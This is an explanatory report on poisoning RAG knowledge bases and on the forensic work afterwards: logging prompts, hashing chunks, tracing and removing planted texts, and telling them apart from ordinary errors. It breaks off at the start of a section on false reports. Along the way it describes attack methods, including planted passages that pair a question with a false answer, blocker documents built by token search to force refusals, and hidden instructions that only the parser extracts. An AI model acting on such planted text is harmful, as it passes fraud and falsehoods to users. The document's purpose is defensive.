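# Tracing and removing planted documents from retrieval knowledge bases after an incident

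## What happens when a knowledge base is poisoned, and what must be done afterwards?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document store. Companies use RAG for assistants that answer from their own policies and manuals, and search engines use it to summarize web pages. The document store and its index make up the knowledge base. Poisoning a knowledge base means planting false or malicious text in it so that the assistant passes that text on to users.

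After a bad answer is discovered, the operator has to find out which text produced it, where that text came from and what else arrived with it. The operator then has to remove all of it without damaging the rest of the knowledge base. Research on this repair work began later than research on the attacks. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first system for tracing planted texts in RAG.

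### From document to answer

A RAG system does much of its work before anyone asks a question. An import program collects documents and cuts them into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An encoder, a smaller model, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index, a data structure for quickly finding the embeddings close to a given one.

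When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding as well. The retriever scores chunks by their similarity to the question, usually using the dot product or cosine similarity of the embeddings, and picks the K highest-scoring chunks (the top-K). The system then gives the language model a prompt containing the question, the top-K chunks and an instruction to answer from those chunks, so chunks outside the top-K don't affect the answer.

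In an invented example, a company's support assistant tells a customer that the refund period is 90 days, when it is actually 14. The knowledge base holds 100,000 chunks, and the model receives the top five for each question (K = 5). An attacker has planted twelve chunks. Seven concern refunds and rank 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11 and 13 for the customer's question, so the model received three planted chunks and two legitimate ones, at ranks 3 and 5. The other five planted chunks concern different questions, and nobody has complained about those yet. At the start, the company knows only that a customer has complained about a wrong answer to one question.

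### How a planted text works

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks in the top-K for the target question. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the prompt. These conditions can conflict. For example, a text identical to the question would rank very high but would not contain the attacker's answer.

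Zou and colleagues solved this by joining two pieces of text. They had a language model write a false passage of about 30 words, checked that a model reading only this passage gave the target answer, and tried again if it did not. This took between one and three attempts on average. They then added text in front of the passage to get it retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the target question itself, since no other text is more similar to it. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can tune the wording further. In the refund case, a planted chunk might open with "How long do I have to claim a refund?" and continue with a sentence about a new 90-day policy.

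The experiments covered 100 target questions from each of three public question sets, with five planted texts per question. The attacker could neither read the knowledge base nor query the language model. The attack success rate is the share of target questions to which the system gave the attacker's answer. The table gives this rate for the version of the attack that needs no knowledge of the retriever and for each of its two pieces alone.

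| Question set | Legitimate texts in the store | Both pieces | Question only | False passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 3% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 2% | 57% |

The question alone reached the prompt almost every time but almost never changed the answer. The last column matters more to an investigator because it shows that, on HotpotQA, the false passage alone resembled the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it. A planted text can therefore look like an ordinary paragraph, and searching the store for chunks that begin with a question will not find them all.

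These success rates depend on how much correct material answers the same question. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on standard question sets and on versions expanded with many more correct texts. The basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of the standard Natural Questions, but on only 11% after a medium expansion and 3% after a large one, because correct texts pushed the planted ones out of the top-K. An attack that tunes each planted text separately fell less sharply, from 88% to 50% and then 20%. A thesis on building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), cites a reproduction in which success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Size alone can't be the protection, since attacks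 also succeeded in stores of millions. A refund rule that appears on a single policy page is an easier target than one repeated in dozens of help articles.

### Wrong answers and refusals

An attacker may want a system to refuse a question rather than answer it falsely. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that a single planted "blocker" document can make a system decline to answer a particular question. They tried to induce refusals on three grounds: that the context lacks the information, that an answer might encourage harm, or that an answer would be false or misleading. A business could use this to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary.

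The blocker also has two parts. The first is the question itself, included to get the document retrieved, which worked more than 97% of the time. For the second, the researchers tried a plain instruction to ignore the remaining context, a passage written on request by a language model, and text found by trial and error. The trial-and-error search starts with 50 meaningless tokens (word fragments) and changes one at a time. In each round it tests 32 candidate swaps on the live system and keeps the one that brings the response closest to a refusal. It can run for 1,000 rounds. The resulting text contains no instruction for a filter to catch, but an attacker who uses this method should leave an obvious trail of edits and repeated queries in the logs.

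Refusals are harder to notice than wrong answers because language models routinely decline questions and a refusal contains no claim to check. A customer whose assistant can't find the refund period will probably just write to support. The investigator also has no wrong answer, such as "90 days", to search for in the store. Some attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues aim to block every question containing a chosen trigger, such as a company's name. However, nearly all the refusal attacks failed on the expanded question sets.

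### Why filtering does not finish the job

Most published defences act at query time. They try to weaken planted texts as they enter the prompt and leave the store unchanged. In the paper that introduced RAGForensics, Zhang and colleagues compared several of these defences with deleting planted texts from the store. For each pairing of attack and question set, they collected 50 questions on which the attack had worked, so the attack success rate was 100% before any defence.

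In tests of the basic PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, the model still gave the attacker's answer to 72% of the questions after K, the number of chunks retrieved, was raised from 5 to 50. The rate was 50% with RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each chunk separately and discards keywords that few of those answers share. It was 98% with a filter that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. Deleting the texts that RAGForensics traced reduced the rate to zero.

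The same improbability filter did better than deletion on HotpotQA against planted texts tuned to the retriever, cutting the attack's success rate to 6%, compared with 12% for deletion. As a detector, however, the filter wrongly flagged about 80% of the legitimate texts it examined. After deletion, the system answered only 52% of the Natural Questions cases correctly, because removing a false text does not add a true one.

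Even a filter that caught every planted chunk for one question would leave those chunks in the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content enters before retrieval and so persists across queries and sessions. Another assistant may read the same store without the filter, or a customer may word the question in a way the filter handles badly. Blocking only the chunks the model received is also inadequate. If the refund team suppresses the chunks at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the planted chunks at ranks 7 and 8 move up to fourth and fifth place, and the next customer may again be told 90 days.

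### The work after an incident

The response comes down to seven tasks, and most of them depend on the ones before.

1. Preserve the evidence. The team saves the question, the answer, the retrieved chunks with their ranks and a copy of the index before anyone edits the store. A hasty deletion can destroy the only record of what the model received.
2. Establish the cause. Language models also make mistakes unaided, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) treats the separation of such errors from poisoning as part of traceback. An outdated policy page that somebody forgot to withdraw would give the same symptom.
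3. Find the related texts. The three chunks in the prompt should lead to the other four on refunds, and if possible to the five on other questions. Traceback algorithms do the first part of this.
4. Find the source. Some account, feed or web page brought the chunks in, and if it stays connected the next import may bring them back.
5. Remove the planted texts. Where the attacker altered a genuine document, the team needs to restore the earlier version, since deleting the page would lose the real policy too.
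6. Rebuild whatever the system derived from those texts. Eric (2026), a blogger writing in Chinese in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, tested this with a refund policy that an altered version had changed to 180 days. After he revoked the altered version at the source but left the derived text collection alone, all five test queries still read 180 days. It was a small experiment on synthetic data, but the failure needs no elaborate attack to occur.
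7. Verify the result. The team asks the reported question again, in several wordings, and checks that ordinary questions still get correct answers.

### Counting the errors

Tracing can fail by flagging a legitimate text or by missing a planted one. Zhang and colleagues use the standard definitions. Let TP be the number of planted texts that a method flags and FN the number it misses. Let FP be the number of legitimate texts it flags and TN the number it correctly leaves alone. Then:

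- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of legitimate texts wrongly flagged
- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of planted texts missed
- detection accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all examined texts that the method classifies correctly

All three depend on which texts are counted. Suppose a method examines the 20 highest-ranking chunks for the refund question, seven of which are planted, and flags six of the seven plus one legitimate chunk. Its false negative rate is 1 in 7, or 14%, and its false positive rate is 1 in 13, or about 8%. Measured against all twelve planted chunks in the store, its false negative rate is 50%, because it missed one chunk it examined and never examined five others.

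The size of the store also matters when judging a false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the company would lose about 1,000 of its 99,988 legitimate chunks to remove twelve planted ones. Accuracy over the whole store is close to useless as a measure, since a method that flags nothing scores 99.988%.

The attack success rate counts questions, not the planted chunks left in the store. The refund team could remove the planted chunks at ranks 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8 and find that the reported question now retrieves five legitimate chunks and gets the right answer. The planted chunks originally at ranks 11 and 13 would still be in the store, along with the five on other subjects.

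### Documented incidents

The best-documented real case comes from web search. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes answers from web pages, falsely stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 next to an unrelated ABC News report. Press reports traced the story to a Reddit community that invents news to mislead AI models. The community had about 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. DuckDuckGo said the feature had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the result and planned updates.

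Criminals exploit the same weakness for money. Gizmodo, citing the security company Aurascape, reported that scammers had inserted false customer-service numbers into answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Graphika, a firm that studies online manipulation, found an AI summary that gave Apple Pay users a fraudulent support line. Victims have reported financial losses, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025).

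One of these campaigns shows why finding related texts matters. The security company ZeroFox found matching scam content in PDFs on .gov and .edu websites and on forums such as Goodreads (*SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, 2025). Removing one copy would have left the others, and a rule that trusts official domains would have let several through.

There is little public record of poisoning in private company knowledge bases. MITRE, a US non-profit, has an entry for RAG poisoning in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques. The copy of that entry in PromptRiskDB's *RAG Poisoning* lists two cases, both exercises by security researchers. In one, PromptArmor extracted private data from Slack AI with a message in a public channel. In the other, Zenity sent an email that led Microsoft 365 Copilot to give an attacker's bank details to a user preparing a transfer. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS*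 (2026) rates a closely related technique, poisoning data sources that AI agents consult, as only "Feasible", although it rates many other techniques as "Realized".

Nobody seems to know how often such attacks happen. The security vendor Vectra AI found no incidence figure for data poisoning of any kind in the analyst reports and surveys it checked. None of the cases above has a public account of an operator tracing planted chunks through its own store, removing them and testing the result, so the evidence on how well that works comes from experiments.

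## What must have been logged for a bad answer to be reconstructed?

A RAG system normally discards the prompt it assembles once the language model has answered. An investigator needs that prompt to find out why the support assistant told a customer "90 days". Asking the question again a week later may not reproduce the same prompt or answer, because the documents, the index or the model may have changed. The operator must therefore have been logging prompts and answers before the complaint, and also needs a separate log of how each text entered the knowledge base.

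### The record of one answer

The most exact published specification comes from *Needle-in-RAG*, which describes a traceback system called RAGCharacter. The system first runs RAG as usual while writing a trace of each question. If an answer later looks wrong, it goes back to the trace to search for the text responsible. Each trace contains:

- the top-K list, with the identifier of each chunk
- the subset of those chunks that entered the prompt
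- the complete prompt and the model's answer
- offsets, which give the position of each chunk in the prompt, counted in characters

The paper also expects the operator to keep the chunk boundaries and the exact evidence strings. Writing the trace requires no extra language model calls.

RAGCharacter's search masks parts of the stored prompt and queries the model again, without going back to the knowledge base. It therefore doesn't need the version of the index or the embedding model, and the paper's list includes neither. However, its conclusions hold only for the logged prompt. An operator who also wants to repeat the retrieval, perhaps to see which chunks would move up after a deletion, needs more fields, which the table adds to the trace.

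| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Question as typed, with earlier turns of the conversation | The team can't match the complaint to a run or make sense of a follow-up question |
| Search query after any rewriting | A repeat search uses different words and may find different chunks |
| Ranked chunk identifiers and scores | The investigator can't see planted chunks that narrowly missed the prompt |
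| Subset placed in the prompt | Chunks that the model never read come under suspicion |
| Exact text of each chunk | A later edit hides what the model read |
| Full prompt, with offsets | A replay may change the instructions or the order of the chunks as well as the evidence |
| Answer as the model returned it | The team has only the customer's account to compare with a replay |
| Versions of the index and chunking rules | An old identifier may now point to a different passage |
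| Version of the embedding model | The question's new embedding may not be comparable with those in the old index |
| Filters, the user's access rights and the reranker's version | A repeat search may admit, exclude or reorder chunks |
| Version and settings of the language model | A different model may ignore the planted text or fail in another way |

The rewritten query matters because many assistants don't search with the user's own words. If a customer asks about refunds and then types "and for sale items?", the assistant may search for "refund period for sale items", which would retrieve a different set of chunks than the bare follow-up. A reranker, a second model that reorders the first search results, can change the set again.

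Logging more chunks than the model receives is useful. In the refund case, the model read five chunks, but a log of the top ten would also show the planted ones at ranks 7 and 8. The log must then mark which five entered the prompt. RAGCharacter's software defaults to ten if the trace doesn't record how many chunks the model received, so here it would treat five unread chunks as if the model had used them.

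Offsets let the investigator convert a position in a chunk to a position in the prompt, and back. If the second chunk starts at character 1,850 of the prompt and the words "90 days" occupy characters 212 to 218 of that chunk, counting from zero, they occupy characters 2,062 to 2,068 of the prompt. Searching the prompt for "90 days" could find the phrase in several chunks, including a legitimate one about warranties. The log should also state whether offsets count characters or bytes, since a euro sign is one character but three bytes in UTF-8.

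RAGCharacter stores a trace for every question, but by default it investigates only traces whose answer overlaps with the text of a chunk in the prompt. Keeping only these traces to save space would be a mistake, because a refusal contains no wrong answer for the overlap test to match, even if a planted text caused it. In the paper's tests on poisoned question sets, GPT-5 mini declined to answer between 88% and 97% of the time.

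### Why identifiers are not enough

Suppose an attacker changes a genuine refund policy page on 1 March. The assistant answers from it on 5 March, and the attacker restores the original wording on 9 March. The log for 5 March records that the model received chunk 3 of that page. When the investigator opens the chunk on 12 March, it contains the correct 14-day rule. Even without an attacker, a change in the chunking rules could turn chunk 3 into a different passage.

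A more reliable method identifies each text by its content. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 32-byte value that, for practical purposes, no other text shares. If the system logs the hash of each chunk and keeps a copy of the text under that hash, the entry for 5 March will still lead to the altered wording.

The hash can confirm that a backup holds the text the model read, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. The archive therefore has to keep old versions of the text after the live knowledge base has replaced or deleted them, and the assistant must not be able to search that archive. If a system shortens chunks or adds titles to them when building the prompt, the archive should hold the text as the model received it.

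### Why a second run may differ from the first

Retrieval may not repeat exactly even if the operator has recorded every version. Large indexes generally use approximate search, which compares the question with only some of the stored embeddings. HNSW, a widely used method, links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. The links depend on the order in which the chunks arrived and on random choices during construction, so two indexes built from the same chunks can return slightly different lists.

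Small differences in search results matter most near the cutoff for inclusion in the prompt. Suppose the prompt takes the top five chunks, and the chunks at ranks 5 and 6 score 0.812 and 0.811. If the search misses the fifth chunk, the sixth enters the prompt instead. An exact search over all the embeddings is easier to repeat, but it may not return the list that the customer's question originally produced.

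Saving the index avoids rebuilding it. The embeddings for the company's 100,000 chunks take up about 410 MB, at 1,024 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number. Thirty daily copies would need about 12 GB, plus space for the links. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends preserving the state of the vector database, which holds the embeddings, and making forensic copies before containment. The framework is voluntary guidance from a project of the standards body OASIS Open.

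The model's answer can also vary, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. Some services accept a number called a seed to make that choice more repeatable, but OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of fields for logging AI systems, says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely to return same result". The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance warns that models generally won't reproduce an output exactly, and recommends preserving the original raw output.

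The model name in the request may not identify the exact version that answered. The OpenTelemetry list has separate fields for the two, with examples of "gpt-4" for the requested model and "gpt-4-0613" for the one that responded. If the provider has withdrawn the version that answered, the team has to replay the prompt on another model, and the result is weaker evidence of what happened in the original event.

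A single replay can mislead because answers vary between replays. Suppose the stored prompt produces the bad answer, "90 days", in 60% of replays. If the team removes one chunk and the bad answer is missing from one replay, this is weak evidence that the chunk caused it, since 40% of replays omit it anyway. If removing the chunk had no effect, five independent replays would all omit the bad answer only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

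### The log of what entered the store

The answer log can show that the model read a planted chunk, but it can't show how the chunk got there. For that, the import program has to write an entry whenever it adds, changes or deletes a text. A useful entry contains:

- the source, such as a web address, shared folder or data feed
- the account that supplied the text
- the time of the import
- hashes of the original file and of each chunk taken from it
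- the version of the parser, the program that extracts text from the file
- the parent document and the chunk's position in it

If an automatic connector copies an entire company wiki, the account field in every entry may name the connector rather than the person who edited the page. The import program should also copy the editor's name and the wiki's revision number, because the wiki may later lose or overwrite that history.

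The two hashes help when a document looks harmless on screen. *Needle-in-RAG* cites attacks that hide instructions in text that the parser extracts but a reviewer opening the file cannot see. If the team has the original file and knows which parser version was used, it can repeat the extraction and compare the result with the chunk in the knowledge base.

The chunk's hash connects the two logs. In the refund page example, the answer log for 5 March contains the hash of the false text. The ingestion log lists the same hash alongside the import on 1 March and the account that made the edit. The investigator can then look for other texts from the same source. The system must compute the hash the same way for both logs, since even an added space would change it.

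### The cost of keeping everything

Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 questions a day and logs ten chunks for each, with 2 KB of text per chunk. Copying the text into every log entry would take 2 GB of storage a day, or 730 GB a year.

Most of this is repeated text. The company's 100,000 chunks total only 200 MB, so storing each chunk once under its hash saves most of the space. The table assumes that 1% of the chunks change each day, that each reference to a chunk takes 64 bytes, and that a question and its answer together take 2 KB.

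| Daily storage | Chunk text in every entry | Chunk text stored once |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk text | 2,000 MB | 2 MB |
| References, ranks, scores and offsets | 64 MB | 64 MB |
| Questions and answers | 200 MB | 200 MB |
| Total | 2,264 MB | 266 MB |

The second method also needs the initial 200 MB. Neither total includes the full prompt, which would repeat the text of the five chunks the model received and add at least 1 GB a day. The operator can avoid storing the full prompt by keeping each version of the prompt template and rebuilding the prompt from its parts. A hash of the original prompt then shows whether the rebuilt one is identical.

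Operators of busy systems often reduce the volume further by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is adequate for measuring speed but poor for investigating complaints. If an operator keeps 1% of traces, the chance of having the one behind a particular complaint is 1%. If a planted text affected 50 answers, the chance of having the trace for at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

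### Privacy and retention

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. Customers type names, order numbers and sometimes medical details into their questions, and an internal assistant may retrieve passages from personnel files. A log that copies this material can expose it to people who have no access to the original. The developer Holloran (2026) warns in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that an outside tracing service probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

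Investigators would prefer to keep all logs, since a planted text can sit unnoticed for months. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and gives people a right to have it erased in many circumstances. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges in its guidance that resources are also limited, and recommends setting retention goals when designing the system.

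A reasonable compromise is to keep some parts of the record longer than others. The company might delete questions and answers after 30 days but keep the times and chunk hashes for a year. It could then still count how many prompts had contained a planted chunk, though it could no longer read the questions. The ingestion log usually contains less personal data than the answer log, so the company could keep it longer. Once a complaint arrives, the team should suspend automatic deletion for the relevant traces.

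Redaction, which removes names and other personal details before storage, makes replay less exact because the model no longer receives the same prompt. Replacing each name with a placeholder of the same length preserves the offsets, but the replayed answer may still differ. An alternative is to encrypt the original text and give the keys only to the incident team. If each customer's text has its own key, destroying that key makes the text unreadable everywhere, including in backups. The shared chunk archive needs separate rules because one chunk may appear in thousands of traces.

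### Protecting the logs from tampering

An attacker who can edit the knowledge base may also be able to edit its logs. *Needle-in-RAG* excludes infrastructure tampering from its scope, so a RAGCharacter trace is only as trustworthy as the system that stores it. The simplest precaution is to send log entries to a separate system where the import program and its administrators can add entries but not change or delete them.

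A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Let rᵢ be the hash of the encrypted log entry i, let H be the hash function, and let ‖ mean that one value follows the other. The system calculates

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

and stores cᵢ with the entry. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches r₅₀₀. Changing r₅₀₀ as well would alter c₅₀₀ and every later value in the chain. An attacker who controls the entire log could recalculate all of them, so the operator should regularly copy the latest value to a place the attacker can't reach, such as another organization's server.

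This arrangement also lets the company erase an encrypted entry when its retention period ends. The chain stays intact as long as the company keeps rᵢ. However, the chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded every event. If the attacker used a stolen account, the log will attribute the attacker's actions to the account's owner.

The logs also contain the planted texts. If the team gives the logs to a language model for analysis, any instructions hidden in those texts may affect that model too. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running these tools in isolated environments.

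### What standards and law require

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to fields such as the model and the prompt. OpenTelemetry calls the record of a single operation a span. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does not require the retrieved text to be logged. The search query and the list of retrieved documents are both optional fields that the operator has to switch on, and each document in the list should have at least an identifier and a score. An operator who records only identifiers and scores could not reconstruct the altered refund page.

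The complete prompt would normally include the text of the chunks, but the OpenTelemetry conventions advise against recording prompts and answers by default because they are often large and sensitive. According to Holloran, the setting OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT controls this and defaults to NO_CONTENT. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span. Software that supports such uploads should also upload content for requests that sampling would otherwise drop. The April 2026 copy of the conventions still had a note that a common way of recording these references needed to be documented.

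OpenTelemetry's list of AI fields also has no entries for prompt offsets, index version, chunking rules or reranker, so an operator would have to add them. Tools may shorten long messages, which could remove the passage that caused the answer. The conventions have since moved to their own repository. Holloran reported on 4 December 2026 that everything there still had the status "Development", meaning names can change.

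The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance comes closer to what an investigation needs. It lists twelve attributes to record, including the time, the user or machine identity, the prompt, the answer, the model's version and a session identifier. It also recommends tracking versions of the system prompt and configuration. The "retrieved_docs" attribute covers documents fetched during RAG, but the guidance doesn't specify whether to record their text or only their identifiers. None of the twelve attributes covers a document's source, content hash or parser.

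The EU's AI Act is binding, but its logging duty applies to systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the reference database and the input data that led to a match. The Act doesn't specifically require other high-risk systems to log retrieved text.

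In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for standalone high-risk systems listed in Annex III moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes mainly bought time. The logging duty would probably cover a RAG system that ranks job applicants but not a refund assistant.

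## Was the bad answer caused by a planted text at all?

A complaint about the 90-day answer has at least five possible explanations. The model may have made the mistake itself. The retriever may have missed the page with the 14-day rule, so the model guessed. A legitimate page may be wrong or out of date. An attacker may have planted a text. Or the complaint may be false, because the answer was correct or the assistant never gave it. The team needs to know which of these happened before it deletes anything.

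### Errors that need no attacker

RAG systems often give wrong answers when nobody is attacking them. For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a system like those companies use and asked it 3,108 English questions on subjects such as finance, law and medicine. An automatic check marked 832 answers (27%) as wrong. The researchers classified each error by the stage where it seemed to begin, leaving out attacks and faulty documents.

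| Stage | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 28.7% | A chunk mentions "the country", but its name is in another chunk |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | The question concerns two companies, but the top chunks cover only one |
| Reranking | 7.1% | The search finds the right chunk, but the reranker puts it below the cutoff |
| Generation | 32.7% | The model mixes up two defendants' sentences |

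The model misread retrieved text in 178 cases and invented content in only 34. These counts are rough because they come from an automatic classifier, which agreed with the researchers' hand labels on the stage of the error in only 57.8% of 377 cases. In a sample of 200 errors from another system, *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributed 32.5% to retrieval, mainly because the store didn't contain the information.

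*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines three failures that an investigator can check for in the log. In a retrieval failure, none of the retrieved chunks comes from the right source. In a packing failure, the text containing the answer is missing from the final prompt. In a generation failure, the model receives that text and still answers wrongly.

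This scheme would misclassify the refund case. If the legitimate chunk at rank 3 states the 14-day rule, the model received the right answer but still said 90 days. That counts as a generation failure, so an engineer might change the model. The investigator should therefore also search the prompt for anything that supports the wrong answer. If nothing in the prompt mentions 90 days, a planted text is less likely, although a hidden instruction or a blocker document could still be the cause.

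You can't tell from the assistant's tone whether a planted text caused a bad answer. In a small test of two models, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found wrong answers that closely echoed misleading passages and expressed high confidence.

Even if the store contains a planted text, that text may not have caused the bad answer. In *Needle-in-RAG*'s tests on poisoned MS-MARCO, five of the six models gave answers that matched no planted answer 25% to 48% of the time. Some of those answers may have been correct, but the wrong ones needed another explanation.

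### Asking the model without documents

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, introduced a traceback system called RAGOrigin and proposed a quick test for whether an error came from the model itself. The investigator asks the model the same question without any documents and compares its reply with the reported answer. If the two match, the investigator attributes the error to the model. To check the test, the researchers collected 100 wrong answers per question set from systems that nobody had attacked. They recognised 97% of these answers as benign.

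That rate may be much lower in a company's own knowledge base. Most of the question sets cover public facts that probably appeared in the model's training data, so the model can have learned wrong answers about them. It's unlikely to have learned any answer about one company's refund period. If the retriever misses the policy page and the model wrongly takes the refund period from a warranty page, that answer will probably differ from the one it gives without documents, even though nobody attacked the system.

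Suppose planted texts caused 100 of 10,000 reported errors, and the model's answer without documents fails to match the reported one in 95 of those 100 cases. At the published rate, 3% of the other 9,900 errors, or 297, would also fail to match. Planted texts would then account for 95 of 392 mismatches, or 24%. If the test recognised only 30% of benign errors, the other 6,930 would be mismatches, and planted texts would account for only 1.4% of all mismatches.

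A match can also be misleading, and the 97% figure doesn't measure how often the test would miss a real attack. Suppose the model answers that refunds are allowed for 30 days when it has no documents, and an attacker plants a text that also says 30 days. With only the genuine policy page, the model would answer 14 days, but with the planted text added, it answers 30. The planted text caused the error, but the test would attribute it to the model because it removes the genuine page along with the planted one.

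Such matches are more likely with yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. Refusals cause the same problem, because without documents the model may well decline to state the company's refund period, just as it would if a blocker document had caused the refusal.

Even a reliable mismatch can't show whether a document was planted or contains an honest mistake. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They selected the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it one document supporting the old answer. GPT-5.5 abandoned its correct answer on 74 of 83 medical questions.

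Outdated documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt didn't tell the model to trust the document. When the prompt told the model to follow the document, as RAG prompts commonly do, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In all of these cases, the model had answered correctly without documents, so an investigator who treated every mismatch between its answers with and without documents as an attack would have been wrong every time.

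### Removing the suspects and asking again

In the RAGForensics paper, Zhang and colleagues propose running the traceback, removing only the texts it flags and asking the question again. If the system still gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. They give no error rate for this test.

The conclusion is only sound if the traceback has found every relevant planted text. Otherwise, planted chunks from just below the cutoff can move up and produce the same bad answer. RAGForensics reduces this risk by searching until it has found K texts that it classifies as harmless, but one misclassified text could be enough to undermine this safeguard. Removing a planted text that repeats an error the model already makes would also leave the answer unchanged if no remaining document corrected the model. The team should therefore read the flagged texts even when the answer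 stays the same.

If the answer does change, the removed texts probably caused the error. But the answer may also have changed because replays normally vary, which is why the team needs several, or because the removal brought new chunks into the prompt and one of them changed the answer. *Needle-in-RAG* warns about a similar problem when editing a text changes the search results.

It helps to run the test in two ways. Masking the suspect chunks in the stored prompt is the better test of cause because it keeps the other evidence fixed. Removing the chunks from a copy of the index and searching again shows what the next customer would be told after the removal.

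Neither version distinguishes honest texts from planted ones. RAGForensics asks a language model whether each text encourages the reported answer, "regardless of whether it is correct", so it would flag a forgotten page from an old 90-day offer for the same reason as a planted one. The table gives the expected results when the tests work as intended.

| Cause | Evidence in the prompt | Answer without documents | After removing suspects |
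|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own false belief | Nothing supports the bad answer | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Failure to retrieve the right text | The right answer is missing | A guess or a refusal | Still wrong, or a refusal |
| Honest but wrong or outdated document | A chunk supports the bad answer | Usually different | Changes |
| Planted text | A chunk supports the bad answer | Usually different | Changes |
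| False report of a good answer | Legitimate chunks support the answer | Usually different | Changes |

The last three causes produce the same results in both tests. To tell them apart, the team needs to know whether the answer was really wrong and how the text got into the store.

### Evidence of intent

An investigator can start by checking whether the claim was ever true. If the company allowed 90 days until last spring, somebody probably forgot to withdraw a page. A date on that page wouldn't have prevented the error. Ahmed and colleagues found that models made little use of dates alone, although a large Qwen model answered all 50 test cases correctly once the prompt stated exactly when the old evidence stopped applying. If the company has never allowed 90 days, the remaining explanations are a drafting mistake and a planted text.

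Attackers can present a false claim as a recent change. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack that does this. It had the highest success rate in 35 of 45 test settings, including many where the system tried to resolve conflicts between documents. The paper recommends checking that a claimed update is traceable and valid for the time in question. If a chunk announces a "new 90-day policy", the team could ask the policy's owner for the decision behind it and compare the decision's date with the ingestion log.

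A document's wording may offer clues about whether it was planted. *MIRAGE* (2025) includes a checklist for ranking documents by how suspicious they look, with signs such as garbled text, awkward insertions, contradictions, odd formatting and unexpected commands. A command addressed to an AI model is hard to explain in an ordinary document, such as a refund page. The other signs are weaker, since a badly scanned PDF can be garbled and a well-written false paragraph may show none of them.

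The text's history is usually more informative. Suspicious signs include:

- several documents that make the same false claim and come from one new account
- an edit that somebody reversed soon after the bad answer
- text that the parser extracts but a reader can't see
- a change that benefits someone, such as a new bank account or support number

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A migration script may upload hundreds of pages from one account, and an employee may quickly correct their own mistake. An attacker using a stolen account can also look like a careless employee. The team can block a false text before it knows whether someone planted it deliberately, but the answer affects how widely it needs to search for related texts.

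### False reports

Someone who can't edit the knowledge base may still be able to damage it through the feedback button. In a false-report attack, the attacker reports good answers as bad so that the operator deletes the legitimate documents those answers were based on.

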